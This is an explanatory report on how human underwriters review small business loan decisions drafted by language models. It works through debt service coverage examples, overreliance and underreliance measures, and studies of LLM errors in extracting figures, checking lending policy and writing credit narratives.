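# Human underwriter oversight of credit decisions generated by language models for small business loans: evidence on reliance and error

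## How small business loans are underwritten and how reliance is measured

Underwriting means judging whether a borrower will repay a loan. When a small firm applies to a bank, an underwriter (often a loan officer) reads the firm's accounts, works out whether its earnings cover the payments, and writes up the case. The underwriter then decides the outcome or recommends one to someone more senior. Lenders have begun to give parts of this work to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read documents and write assessments. The LLM drafts the case and recommends whether to lend, and a human underwriter reviews the draft before the bank commits any money.

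The value of an underwriter's review depends equally on how the underwriter treats wrong and right recommendations. Few researchers have studied either with LLMs and real small business loans. Most evidence from working lenders concerns predictive credit models, an older kind of system that turns an applicant's data into a risk estimate or recommendation without generating prose.

### From the tax return to the decision

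The documents a small business must submit for a loan vary with the lender and the size of the loan. The US Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that guarantees part of many bank loans to small firms, publishes detailed requirements that are a useful guide. The current version took effect on October 1, 2026, according to the agency's list of versions, *Lender and Development Company Loan Programs*. For a loan of more than $350,000 to an existing business, SBA's *SOP 50 10 8.1 Appendix 20* (2026) requires the lender to review the three most recent years of tax returns, or of balance sheets and income statements with a schedule of debts, plus an interim statement. The lender also reviews the credit reports of the firm, its associates and any guarantors.

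Next, someone enters the figures into a standard grid, which lenders call spreading. Each line of a tax return goes into a fixed category so that the underwriter can compare years and compute ratios. This takes judgment, such as deciding whether a bakery's income came from selling bread or from a one-time insurance payment after a flood, and how much the owner drew for herself. SBA expects the lender to justify such adjustments. It also expects a balance sheet redrawn as if the loan were already in place, and a set of ratios that includes short-term assets to short-term debts and total debt to tangible net worth.

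Most financial statements that small businesses give lenders are unaudited. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, collected survey responses in 2022 from more than a quarter of the country's banks. In the resulting *Small Business Lending Survey* (FDIC, 2024), 94% of banks reported that they evaluate unaudited statements for most or all loans of $250,000, and only 15% evaluate audited ones that often. Some errors are therefore already in the documents before a model or underwriter reads them.

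A business's accounts are hard information, meaning they are recorded and countable. Soft information is contextual, such as whether the owner is credible or whether her plan for a second shop makes sense on the proposed street. The FDIC points out that soft information can be "hardened", as when a loan officer gives a business plan a numerical grade. Banks differ a good deal in how much soft information reaches the decision. Someone who decides on the loan meets the applicant at 89% of small banks, compared with 39% of large banks. An underwriter who has met the applicant can check a language model's decision against information that isn't in her tax returns, whereas an underwriter with only the file has the same documents the model used.

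The underwriter then writes the credit memo, which makes the case for or against the loan and gives the figures, the risks and a recommendation. SBA's list of what it should cover includes the history of the business, its managers' experience, cash flow, working capital for the next twelve months, collateral and the reasons for approval. An LLM would draft this memo, and other people rely on it. FDIC found that 79% of banks need no more than one level of approval for a small, simple loan, but 73% may need three or more for a large, complicated one. Senior approvers may know the bakery mainly through the memo.

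When SBA has delegated authority to a lender, it issues a loan number without first reviewing the credit analysis, so the analysis may go unchecked outside the bank for years. SBA reviews it later if the lender asks the agency to honour the guarantee or if the agency is inspecting the lender.

### The debt service coverage ratio

The most important figure in the memo is the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash flow available for debt payments divided by the payments due in the same period. Under SBA's rules, cash flow is the primary source of repayment, and a lender must decline an applicant whose cash flow gives no reasonable assurance of repayment, no matter how good the collateral is.

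Suppose the bakery made a net profit of $88,000 last year. The underwriter adds back $32,000 of interest, $15,000 of income tax and $60,000 of depreciation, a non-cash accounting charge for wear on equipment, for a total of $195,000. Interest is added back because the debt payments already include it, so subtracting it here would count it twice. The bakery owes $66,000 a year on existing debts and would owe $84,000 a year on the new loan, or $150,000 in all. The ratio is 195,000 / 150,000 = 1.30, so the bakery passes if the lender's minimum is 1.25.

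The bakery passes narrowly, since a $7,500 fall in cash flow would bring it down to the minimum. Either of two errors could hide a failing ratio without making the memo read any worse. If the owner forgot to list an equipment loan that costs her $12,000 a year, the true ratio is 195,000 / 162,000, or 1.20, and the bakery fails. If the debts are complete but $15,000 of the cash flow was the one-off insurance payment, the ratio is 180,000 / 150,000, which is also 1.20.

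Underwriters know that the coverage ratio can leave out some of a firm's debts. For loans of $350,000 or less, SBA requires lenders to review two months of the firm's bank statements to check whether the ratio includes all its debts. *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026), an SBA notice effective March 1, ended the agency's use of a commercial credit score to screen these loans, so SBA now relies more on the lender's own analysis. A wrong ratio can also change who reviews the file, since 67% of banks told the FDIC that insufficient coverage increases the number of approval levels.

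A loan with a miscalculated ratio may still be repaid. The SBA's minimum is 1.15 for larger loans and 1.10 for smaller ones, so a bakery with a ratio of 1.20 would fail this hypothetical lender's test but pass the SBA's, and its owner might well repay. Studies that score reviewers on catching wrong figures therefore measure something different from studies that score them on loan repayment.

### Scores and written assessments

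A predictive credit model returns a number or a category. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) describes one at a large US commercial bank. The scorecard gives points for each of a borrower's characteristics, adds them up and converts the total into a preliminary risk rating from 1 (low) to 15 (high). A manager then sets the final rating, using the preliminary rating and whatever else the bank knows about the borrower. A fixed scorecard always produces the same rating from the same inputs, so a bank can compare thousands of past ratings with what the borrowers later did. The SBA requires such statistical proof from lenders that use scoring models in its Express programme for loans up to $500,000.

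An LLM returns a document that may contain dozens of figures and judgments, any of which can be wrong even when the final recommendation is right. For example, an LLM might calculate a bakery's debt service coverage as 1.30 when the true figure is 1.45, an error that doesn't change the decision. It can also draw a poor conclusion from correct figures. To check the document, the reviewer has to go back to the sources line by line, which is most of the work the LLM was supposed to save.

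Fluent explanations can also mislead readers about where a recommendation came from. A bank might take its recommendation from a predictive model and have an LLM write the supporting text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, built a similar arrangement outside lending. A random forest, which pools the results of many decision trees, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. The researchers then prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to explain how each feature of the case supported the prediction. They state that the text is GPT-4's justification and may not reflect how the forest reached its prediction. They would have used the same prompt to get reasons for the opposite prediction if the forest had made it, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the recommendation is correct.

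### Which files a person sees

Human review can mean that a person looks at every file, or only at the files a system refers. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by the German research institute Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), draws on interviews with people involved in credit decisions and describes a system that sorts applications like a traffic light. Green applications are approved, red ones are rejected, and yellow ones go to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff have no authority over green or red cases, apart from occasional special arrangements. The systems mostly used fixed if-then rules, and the study was not specific to small business loans, but the same arrangement would work with any automated system.

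Most small business lending in the United States involves a person. Only 3% of banks fully automate the process, and only for very small loans, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC survey* (2024). Large banks automate the most. FDIC found that 28% of them can approve a $25,000 loan automatically, 11% a $250,000 loan and 1% a $1 million loan. These systems are credit-scoring models that use numerical inputs, and the survey answers date from 2022, before LLMs could have had much effect.

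In a traffic light system, analysts review only yellow files, so nobody has a chance to catch an error in a green or red one. If a lender reports how well its analysts correct the machine on yellow files, the result covers a selected and probably harder group and is not evidence about the other files.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Li and colleagues define overreliance as the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that the person follows. Underreliance is the share of its correct recommendations that the person overrides. An override is any final decision that differs from the machine's recommendation. Lower is better for both measures.

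Automation bias and algorithm aversion may explain the counts. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including failing to notice what the machine left out, such as the bakery's unlisted equipment loan. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. A high overreliance figure does not establish automation bias, because the reviewer may have had only ten minutes, checked everything and found nothing in the file that revealed the error, or reached the same wrong answer unaided. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what the reviewer would have decided without the machine.

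In a hypothetical example, a model makes recommendations on 1,000 loan files and is right on 900, meaning that it recommended approval for borrowers who would repay and refusal for those who would not. A reviewer goes through all 1,000 files, corrects 30 of the 100 errors, and wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct recommendations.

| | Reviewer follows | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
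| Model right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The reviewer accepts 70 of the model's 100 wrong recommendations, so overreliance is 70%, and rejects 45 of its 900 correct ones, so underreliance is 5%. The final decision is right on 855 + 30 = 885 of the 1,000 files, or 88.5%, compared with 90% if the reviewer had accepted every recommendation.

A reviewer who overrides only one correct recommendation in twenty can still add more errors than they remove, because there are nine times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. Each right override removes one error and each wrong override adds one, so if all errors are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. Here only 30 of 75 were right (40%), so overriding produced a net increase of 15 errors.

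The same reviewer would improve accuracy when paired with a less accurate model. If the model were right on 800 of 1,000 files and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, the reviewer would correct 60 of the 200 errors and wrongly overturn 40 of the 800 correct recommendations, raising accuracy from 80% to 82%. At these rates, review raises accuracy only when the model is right less than about 86% of the time. A finding that human review helps or hurts therefore applies to a particular pairing of reviewer and model, and it may no longer hold when the lender installs a better model.

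It also supports referring files selectively. Suppose the 90% model can pick out 200 doubtful files that contain 60 of its 100 errors. At the same rates, the reviewer corrects 18 of those errors and wrongly changes 7 of the 140 correct recommendations, raising overall accuracy to 91.1%. However, no one reviews the other 40 errors. It is also unclear whether a reviewer's rates would stay the same if every file were a hard case.

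### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

Lenders do not in fact regard all mistakes as equal. A bad approval, a loan to a borrower who then fails to repay, can cost the bank much of the principal. A wrong rejection, the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid, costs it the profit on one loan. (It may cost the baker her second shop, but that loss is not on the bank's books.)

Whether overrides save money depends on the cost of a bad approval (B), the cost of a wrong rejection (R), and the share of overrides that are right (p). Changing an approval to a refusal saves B when the override is right and costs R when it is wrong, so these overrides save money on average when p is greater than R / (B + R). Changing a refusal to an approval saves R when right and costs B when wrong, so p must be greater than B / (B + R). If the two costs are equal, both thresholds are one half. If a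 bad approval costs five times as much as a wrong rejection, overrides to refusal save money on average when more than one in six is right, while overrides to approval need more than five in six to be right.

The 75 overrides discussed earlier might consist of 50 that turned approvals into refusals, 22 of them correctly, and 25 that turned refusals into approvals, 8 of them correctly. If a wrong refusal costs the bank one unit and a bad approval costs five, the overrides towards refusal save 22 × 5 = 110 units and cost 28, a gain of 82. Those towards approval save 8 and cost 17 × 5 = 85, a loss of 77. The reviewer therefore saves the bank 5 units overall despite lowering its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and would have saved 82 by overriding only towards refusal.

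Whether the overrides were worth making depends on the five-to-one ratio, which is an assumption. Collateral lowers the cost of a bad approval. A government guarantee also lowers it for the bank, because taxpayers cover part of the loss. If a study reports only accuracy, readers cannot tell whether the overrides were worthwhile.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Field data are records of decisions that a lender made in the ordinary course of business. They show what experienced people do when money is at stake, across many decisions and years. Harding and Vasconcelos studied 37,449 rating events for 4,414 business customers of various sizes between 2010 and 2018, and found that managers often changed the scorecard's rating, usually towards higher risk. They did not assess whether the managers were right to do so, partly because the data contained only 359 defaults and the bank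 often renegotiated loans before they reached default. Managers could also alter a firm's balance sheet figures before the scorecard ran, and the data did not record those changes.

Field data do not show whether applicants the bank refused would have repaid. The bank can observe what happens when a reviewer overrides a refusal and lends, but not what would have happened if a reviewer had not overridden an approval. When defaults are costly, these overrides of approvals may be the most valuable. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but every method requires assumptions.

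In a field experiment, the lender randomly chooses which loan officers or files receive the machine's recommendation, or a particular way of displaying it. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the recommendation or display caused it, even if reviewers override unusual files for reasons missing from the records. The experiment still can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Loans also take months or years to go bad, and the results cover only one lender's staff using one system.

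Laboratory tasks give researchers the most control, because they know the right answer in every case, can plant errors, and can compute overreliance and underreliance in full. Li and colleagues could compute both measures for 284 paid online participants, who each made 15 decisions. Adding GPT-4's analysis to the predictive model's recommendation, either all at once or feature by feature, made no significant difference to accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. But the participants were not underwriters, the median session took about eight minutes, and no real loans were involved. The predictive model was also right only 76% of the time when predicting income and 62% when predicting reoffending, far below the 90% in the example above, so there were many more errors for a human to correct.

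Some studies take a middle approach and have real loan officers review past applications. The officers have the relevant expertise, and researchers can score their decisions against known outcomes, although usually only for applicants who received a loan. But the officers know that their decisions won't affect a borrower or lead to a loss under their name, and it is hard to guess whether this makes them more careless with the model's advice or more willing to disagree with it.

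## What a language model makes of financial statements and where it errs

To draft a credit memo, an LLM takes figures from the financial statements, calculates the ratios, compares them with the lender's policy, writes the narrative and recommends an outcome. An error at one step carries through to later steps. Some errors are obvious from the memo, but others can't be detected by reading it alone.

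### A debt in the notes

Suppose the bakery's accounts come with notes, but an LLM works only from the list of debts. It gets the same coverage ratio as before (195,000 / 150,000 = 1.30, against the lender's minimum of 1.25) and recommends approval. However, a note near the end discloses a loan from an oven manufacturer that costs the bakery another $2,500 a month, or $30,000 a year. The true ratio is 195,000 / 180,000, or about 1.08, which is below the lender's minimum and, this time, also below the SBA's lower minimums.

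The memo reads well and its arithmetic is right. It contains one faint clue to the missing oven loan. The $32,000 of interest that the LLM added back to profit includes interest on that loan, so it is slightly too high for the debts in the memo. But $32,000 of the $66,000 a year that the firm pays on those debts could easily be interest, so few reviewers would question the figure. To find the loan, the reviewer has to read the notes to the accounts or notice the $2,500 payments in the bakery's bank statements.

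Other errors in the same memo would be easier to see.

| Step | Possible error in the bakery's memo | Can a reviewer see it from the memo alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Leaves out the oven loan | No |
| Extraction | Uses last year's depreciation | Only if the memo shows both years |
| Calculation | Adds up the cash flow as $205,000 | Yes, if the memo lists the components |
| Policy | Applies a minimum of 1.15, not 1.25 | Yes, if the reviewer knows the policy |
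| Narrative | Describes "steady growth" after one good year | Only if the memo gives sales for each year |
| Recommendation | Recommends approval with a ratio below the minimum | Yes |

Most measurements of how often LLMs make such errors come from tests that used the filings of large listed companies and involved no underwriters or live loans. A small business's accounts are shorter than those filings but less standardised, so the error rate on them could be higher or lower.

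### Extraction

Nandula (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested ten small open models, which an organisation can run on its own hardware. Each of the 1,000 questions named an item, a company and a period, and came with three pages from a company's annual or quarterly report. The model had to give the figure, the page and an exact quote containing the figure. On the 875 questions answerable from those pages, accuracy ranged from 17.1% for OLMo-3-7B to 82.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

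Accuracy depended heavily on where the figure was. Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered 94% of questions about current figures in the main statements, 88% of those about tables in the notes, and 58% of those about numbers in prose. If the bakery's accountant described the oven loan in a sentence, even the best of these models might well misread it. The much larger models that a big bank can afford are probably more accurate. But Nandula's questions named the figure to look for, while an LLM drafting a memo has to find the oven loan in the notes without being told it is there.

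Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FinanceComplexQA*, treat this kind of failure separately. They recorded the evidence needed to answer each of 2,026 questions about financial documents. If a system misses a necessary table, chart or footnote, they call the failure an evidence omission. If it finds all the evidence and still reaches the wrong conclusion, they call it a reasoning or calculation error. A reviewer has some chance of catching a reasoning error, because the memo includes the evidence. The missing oven loan is an evidence omission, and nothing in the memo would reveal it to the reviewer.

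The models Nandula tested also misread figures. They often quoted a genuine passage from the right page but gave the wrong value. Of 944 such answers, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contained four figures, but picked the wrong one.

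A reviewer would notice most scale errors in a bakery's memo, because a bakery is unlikely to have made $88 million. They could more easily miss that the model used last year's depreciation instead of this year's, since both figures look plausible. A quote beside each figure helps the reviewer find the right line, but they still have to check the column heading to confirm the year.

When an answer failed an automatic check, Nandula told the model which one and let it try again. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed every check, and for four models that number rose significantly. A model can pass on the second attempt by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong figure. Letting models reason at length before answering worked better. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, it cut wrong answers that passed every check from 110 to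 61 per 1,000 answers.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to an underwriter's daily work, though it concerns mortgages. It tested seven models on 47 questions adapted from those users had asked a working loan chatbot, with synthetic bank statements and applicant profiles. It scored answers by F1, which penalises both missing items and wrong additions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 80.8%, GPT-5.5 scored 79.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.1%.

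The stronger models rarely left anything out. When asked to list transactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro never omitted a correct one, but it included at least one wrong transaction 36.7% of the time. This is some evidence that omission isn't the typical error, at least when the document is short (about 34 transactions per statement) and the question asks for every transaction of one kind. If an LLM made the same mistake with the bakery's debts, it might count a supplier's invoice as a loan payment, which would lower the coverage ratio and risk a wrong rejection.

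Toles and colleagues also examined 36 of Gemini's wrong answers by hand. In ten of them, Gemini had failed to match values properly, for example by accepting rent payments that exceeded the total in the applicant's profile. The same kind of matching would expose the oven loan, because the payments appear in the bakery's bank statements but not in its list of debts.

Asking the model the same thing twice is a weak safeguard. Toles and colleagues made two sets of documents for each question and answer. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to be wrong on the second set if it had been wrong on the first as if it had been right, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. The models mostly repeated the same mistake, such as treating all wire transfers as international, rather than erring at random.

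### Calculation

Calculation errors are the easiest for a reviewer to catch. The coverage ratio takes a few additions and one division, so a reviewer can redo it in a minute if the memo lists the components. A lender can also calculate the ratio in a spreadsheet instead of relying on the model.

LLMs that calculate unaided need checking. Panda (2026) summarises earlier results in *FinVerBench*. On FAITH, a 2025 benchmark, the top models got 95.6% of simple lookups right but almost none of the calculations with several variables. On FinSheet-Bench (2026), the score of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 82.4% to 48.6% on complex spreadsheets. Panda also cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4-Turbo, with a document search tool, failed or refused to answer 81% of questions about company filings, though that result is too old to be much of a guide to current models.

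A lender might have a second LLM check the first one's work, but Panda's test suggests that the second model can report errors that aren't there. Panda took the financial statements of 43 large US companies, altered single figures to create faulty copies, and gave models a checklist of accounting relationships to verify. The main comparison used 43 clean sets and 62 faulty ones. In nine of the fourteen complete runs, the model reported an error in 95% to 100% of the clean statements, which is too often for the warning to be of any use to a reviewer.

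One run caught every altered figure and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 79.0% when Panda rounded the figures as real statements do. So a model can do this task, but a lender can't assume that a given model and prompt will. Small models do badly at a related task. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode found 19% of the errors in a set of financial documents, and only 16% of the errors it reported were real.

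No check of the memo's arithmetic would save the bakery's lender, because 195,000 / 150,000 really is 1.30.

### Comparison with lending policy

Lending policies are long, and some of their rules depend on the borrower's size, country or credit rating. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype checker at Austria's Erste Bank using Claude Opus 4.8. The model turned the 90 paragraphs of the bank's corporate lending policy into 36 rules, then checked 11 real corporate loan applications against each rule. These applications are files that account managers prepare to support a lending decision, and they were not specifically for small business loans.

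The bank already knew of 13 policy exceptions (departures from policy that staff may allow but must document) in these files, and the checker marked 11 of them. In one of the two misses, arguably a matter of labelling, it identified that the exception applied but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception.

The other miss is closer to the bakery's case. The new loan had no covenants, which are conditions a borrower must meet, such as maintaining a certain ratio. The end of the file listed covenants from an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to, so it didn't flag a problem. A reviewer who saw only the model's verdict would have had no reason to check the file.

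The checker also found exceptions that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral, and correctly flagged that one file lacked a required analysis of industry risk. This is good evidence that an LLM can add to human review at this step, though it comes from only 11 files.

Voboril reports that the checker tended to flag too much. Of 396 checks, 106 did not return a clean pass, which is nearly ten per application, though some concerned the same issue. Voboril did not count how many findings were false alarms, because sorting them all would have taken too much expert time. A bank that used the system would have to spend expert time sorting the findings in every file.

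A reviewer who knows the policy can usually tell from the memo whether the LLM applied the right rule, but not whether it applied the rule to the right number. In the bakery's case, the LLM correctly finds that 1.30 is above 1.25, but the reviewer can't tell from the memo whether 1.30 is the right figure.

### Narrative

Errors in the narrative are often exaggerations. *FinSAgent* (2026), which presents a system for answering questions about company filings, lists such errors: invented trends, unsupported comparisons, and conclusions that go further than the documents justify. A reviewer can catch an invented trend if the memo also includes the yearly figures. An inflated judgment about the owner is harder to spot without the original notes.

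*Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a loan officer's assessment of a borrower at a Chinese bank who later defaulted. The officer wrote that the borrower understood the consequences of default and that "no obvious factors might affect his willingness to repay." ChatGPT rewrote the assessment and concluded that the borrower had "the willingness and ability to repay," although the officer's remark concerned only willingness. ChatGPT also credited the borrower with a stable social status, which is not in the printed extract from the officer's assessment.

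Automated scoring may not catch content that a language model invents. *Evidence-Supported Credit Risk Report Generation Using News-Centric Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compares two ways of having an LLM write credit risk reports on five small and medium-sized firms. An automatic evaluator that scored the reports was less sensitive to invented content than the financial experts who also scored them. Five firms is a very small sample, but a lender that relies on software to grade its memos should at least compare the grades with an expert's.

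### Whether rewritten assessments predict default

Despite its exaggerations, an LLM's version of an assessment could still be more useful than the original if it is clearer. Wu and colleagues tested this on 2,460 loans to small and very small businesses from 2008 and 2009. Loan officers had visited the borrowers and written a short assessment of each. ChatGPT turned every assessment into a list of factors for and against repayment, without seeing the firm's accounts. The study used the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, so it is outdated as a measure of what LLMs can do.

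They then trained neural networks to predict default from the borrower's data and one of the two texts. All the loans had already ended, no underwriter read the rewritten versions, and no lending decision depended on them.

Models predicted default better with ChatGPT's texts by one measure and with the officers' texts by another. The first measure, the AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is chance. With the best-performing type of network, the AUC was 0.710 with ChatGPT's texts, 0.667 with the officers' texts and 0.616 with no text. The second measure, the PRAUC, focuses on how well a model picks out the rare defaulters. It was 0.203 with the officers' texts and 0.099 with ChatGPT's.

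ChatGPT's versions helped to sort borrowers in general, but the officers' own words were better for identifying the riskiest. Wu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT softened the language about those borrowers and made them sound more like everyone else. They also estimated that the model with the officers' texts earned more profit if the bank rejected fewer than about 70 of the 738 test borrowers, and the model with ChatGPT's texts earned more if it rejected more. Profit was highest with fewer than 20 rejections, where the officers' texts were generally better at finding defaulters.

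None of these differences is reliable, because only 60 of the borrowers defaulted, which leaves about 18 in the test set. Moving one of them from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top would change the AUC by 1/18, or 0.056, which is more than ChatGPT's whole advantage. The paper's narrow confidence intervals describe the average over 5,000 resamples, so they don't remove this problem.

In most cases, a model given both the officer's original note and the LLM's version did better than a model given only one of them. This is a reason for lenders to keep the original note on file with the LLM's version.

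### The recommendation and the reasons for it

If an LLM's recommendation contradicts the figures in its own memo, a reviewer can immediately see the problem. More often, the recommendation follows from those figures and is only as good as they are. For example, approving the bakery's loan would be reasonable if the ratio were 1.30.

An LLM can also estimate directly whether a borrower will repay. Early results were mixed and are now dated. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 matched traditional credit models after seeing a few examples, but they conclude that LLMs used this way often fall short of those models.

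If an LLM only explains a predictive credit model's recommendation, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer needs to know whether the LLM's reasons are what drove the prediction. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested this with 39,239 consumer loans from the online lender LendingClub. They trained two predictive credit models, a logistic regression and a more complex model that combines many decision trees. For each prediction, they ranked the 24 borrower and loan characteristics by how much each had contributed, and asked GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce the same ranking. The study had no human reviewers and no live loans.

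When the LLMs received the ranking of factors and had to reproduce it, they made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, changing "2 years" to "2 months" in the name of a characteristic. When they received only the borrower's data, the loan's outcome and the predicted risk, and had to name the four most important factors, an average of 6% to 23% of their choices were among the credit model's actual top four, depending on the pairing of LLM and credit model. Picking four of the 24 characteristics at random would match about 17%, and three of the six pairings did worse than that. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the range to between 18% and 52%.

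Geng and colleagues suspect that the LLMs fell back on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Underwriters hold many of the same ideas, so reasons based on them sound right, and nothing in the memo would show that they came from the LLM rather than the credit model. The reviewer has to find out whether the lender's system gave the LLM the credit model's ranking before the LLM wrote the explanation.

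### When applicants use language models

Small business owners can also use LLMs, for example to polish the business plan in a loan application. In *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) simulated how this might affect lending. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite borrowers' descriptions of themselves and their plans in loan requests from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, a website where individuals lent money to each other. The originals were written long before LLMs, and the repayment outcomes of the funded loans are known; more than a third defaulted.

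Online participants, who were not underwriters, rated their willingness to lend 1.45 points higher on a ten-point scale when they read the rewritten versions, although the borrowers' finances were the same.

Cong and colleagues then trained a neural network to simulate the lender, and measured soft information as the improvement in loan selection when the model had the descriptions. Using hard information alone, the simulated lender earned a return of 14.4%. Adding the original descriptions raised this to 23.9%. When borrowers used the LLM and the lender did not adjust, the return was 14.5%, so the text lost almost all of its value. The rate of bad approvals rose from 6.78% to 15.09%, while wrong rejections fell from 21.68% to 18.94%.

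The likely reason is that the descriptions became more alike and lost the clues that had separated good borrowers from bad ones, such as careless spelling or a thin explanation. Wu and colleagues offer much the same explanation for ChatGPT's weakness with the riskiest borrowers, though in their study the lender used the LLM.

Retraining the simulated lender on rewritten descriptions raised its return back to 20.6% and cut its rate of bad approvals to 12.19%. Cong and colleagues attribute the recovery to heavier reliance on hard information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because hard information alone returned only 14.4% in their test. Either the rewritten text still contained useful information, or the two models differed in some other way.

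The exact figures probably don't apply to small business loans from a bank. Prosper's lenders had little besides the listing, whereas a bank has the accounts and sometimes meets the owner. The loss would matter most where the underwriter never meets the applicant and the applicant's written plan is the main source of soft information.

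## How underwriters help correct a model before it is deployed

Underwriters can look for a model's mistakes before it handles any live applications. They rate a sample of its decisions, developers retrain it on the rated cases, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough to use. If underwriters find that a model ignores debts in the notes to the accounts, developers can fix the problem once, so reviewers don't have to catch it in every file.

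Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, tried using human feedback to correct models for small business lending before deployment. They trained five language models to read a short financial report and decide whether to fund or reject the business. Three human experts rated a sample of the decisions over three rounds, and no live loan depended on their ratings. By the end, the best model's decisions matched about 82% of the labels in the data. However, the study doesn't show how much the experts contributed to that result, or whether underwriters decide better with the model than without it.

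### Five small models and 8,400 short reports

The 8,400 reports averaged 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, far less than the three years of tax returns or statements a lender might have to read for a larger loan. A report that short could include the bakery's coverage ratio, but probably not the note about its oven loan.

Four of the models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, where the number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The fifth, BERT-large-uncased, is an older and much smaller model that processes text but doesn't generate it. One of the study's aims was to keep customers' data in-house, and a lender can run any of these models on its own computers. All five are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what LLMs can do now.

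The models had to choose between "fund" and "reject". They didn't have to write a credit memo, and the experts had no spread figures or narrative to check. In this respect the systems were closer to predictive credit models that take text as input.

Sachan and colleagues fine-tuned each model (trained it further on examples of this task) on 4,800 reports. They split the other 3,600 into three sets of 1,200 for validation and improvement, apparently one for each round.

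### Choosing cases by entropy and perplexity

Three experts can't read thousands of reports, so the framework selects some for them. It measures the model's uncertainty by entropy and perplexity, then selects the most reports from the cases where uncertainty is highest, fewer from the middle, and the fewest from those where it is lowest. This uses the experts' time well if uncertain decisions are more often wrong.

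Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. The standard formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each answer. For a choice between funding and rejecting, this becomes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of funding. Entropy is 1 bit when the model is split evenly, 0.88 when one answer has a probability of 70%, and 0.14 when one answer has 98%.

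The formula Sachan and colleagues give for the entropy of a single case has only one term, −p log p. Its maximum is about 0.53 bits, when p is 37%. But they define low-confidence cases as those with an entropy between 0.75 and 1, which no case could reach under the printed formula. The formula also gives about the same low score, 0.15 bits, to probabilities of 3% and 89%.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, gives the standard formula as exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ)), where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/34, its perplexity is 34, as if it were choosing each time among 34 equally likely tokens. Sachan and colleagues' formula leaves out the average over tokens and multiplies the logarithm by another probability,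 whose source they don't explain.

The perplexity figures presumably describe the wording of the reports rather than the choice between funding and rejecting. A model that gave funding and rejecting equal probability would have a perplexity of 2, but the averages for the five models run from 34 to 80. A high perplexity would then mean that a report is unusually worded, not that its decision is wrong. For example, the bakery's list of debts would read like any other whether or not it included the oven loan.

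The printed selection rule also puts a case in the high-confidence group if its perplexity is above a threshold, although Sachan and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign of uncertainty elsewhere in the paper. Their code may be correct despite the errors in the formulas, but another lender couldn't reproduce the selection from the paper.

The framework can expose confident errors mainly through the small share of confident cases that experts review. Suppose 7 of 70 selected cases come from the confident group, and the model is wrong on 5% of that group. The probability that the experts see at least one such error is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. They would need to review 59 confident cases to raise that probability to 95%.

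### What Fleiss' kappa measures

For each selected case, the experts marked whether they agreed with the model's decision and rated the explanation for it as poor, moderate, good or excellent. Sachan and colleagues summarised both sets of ratings with Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much several raters agree beyond what chance would produce.

The formula for kappa is κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ). Aₒ is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of raters who gave a case the same rating, averaged over all cases. Aₑ is the agreement expected if the raters had assigned ratings at random, using each category as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1.

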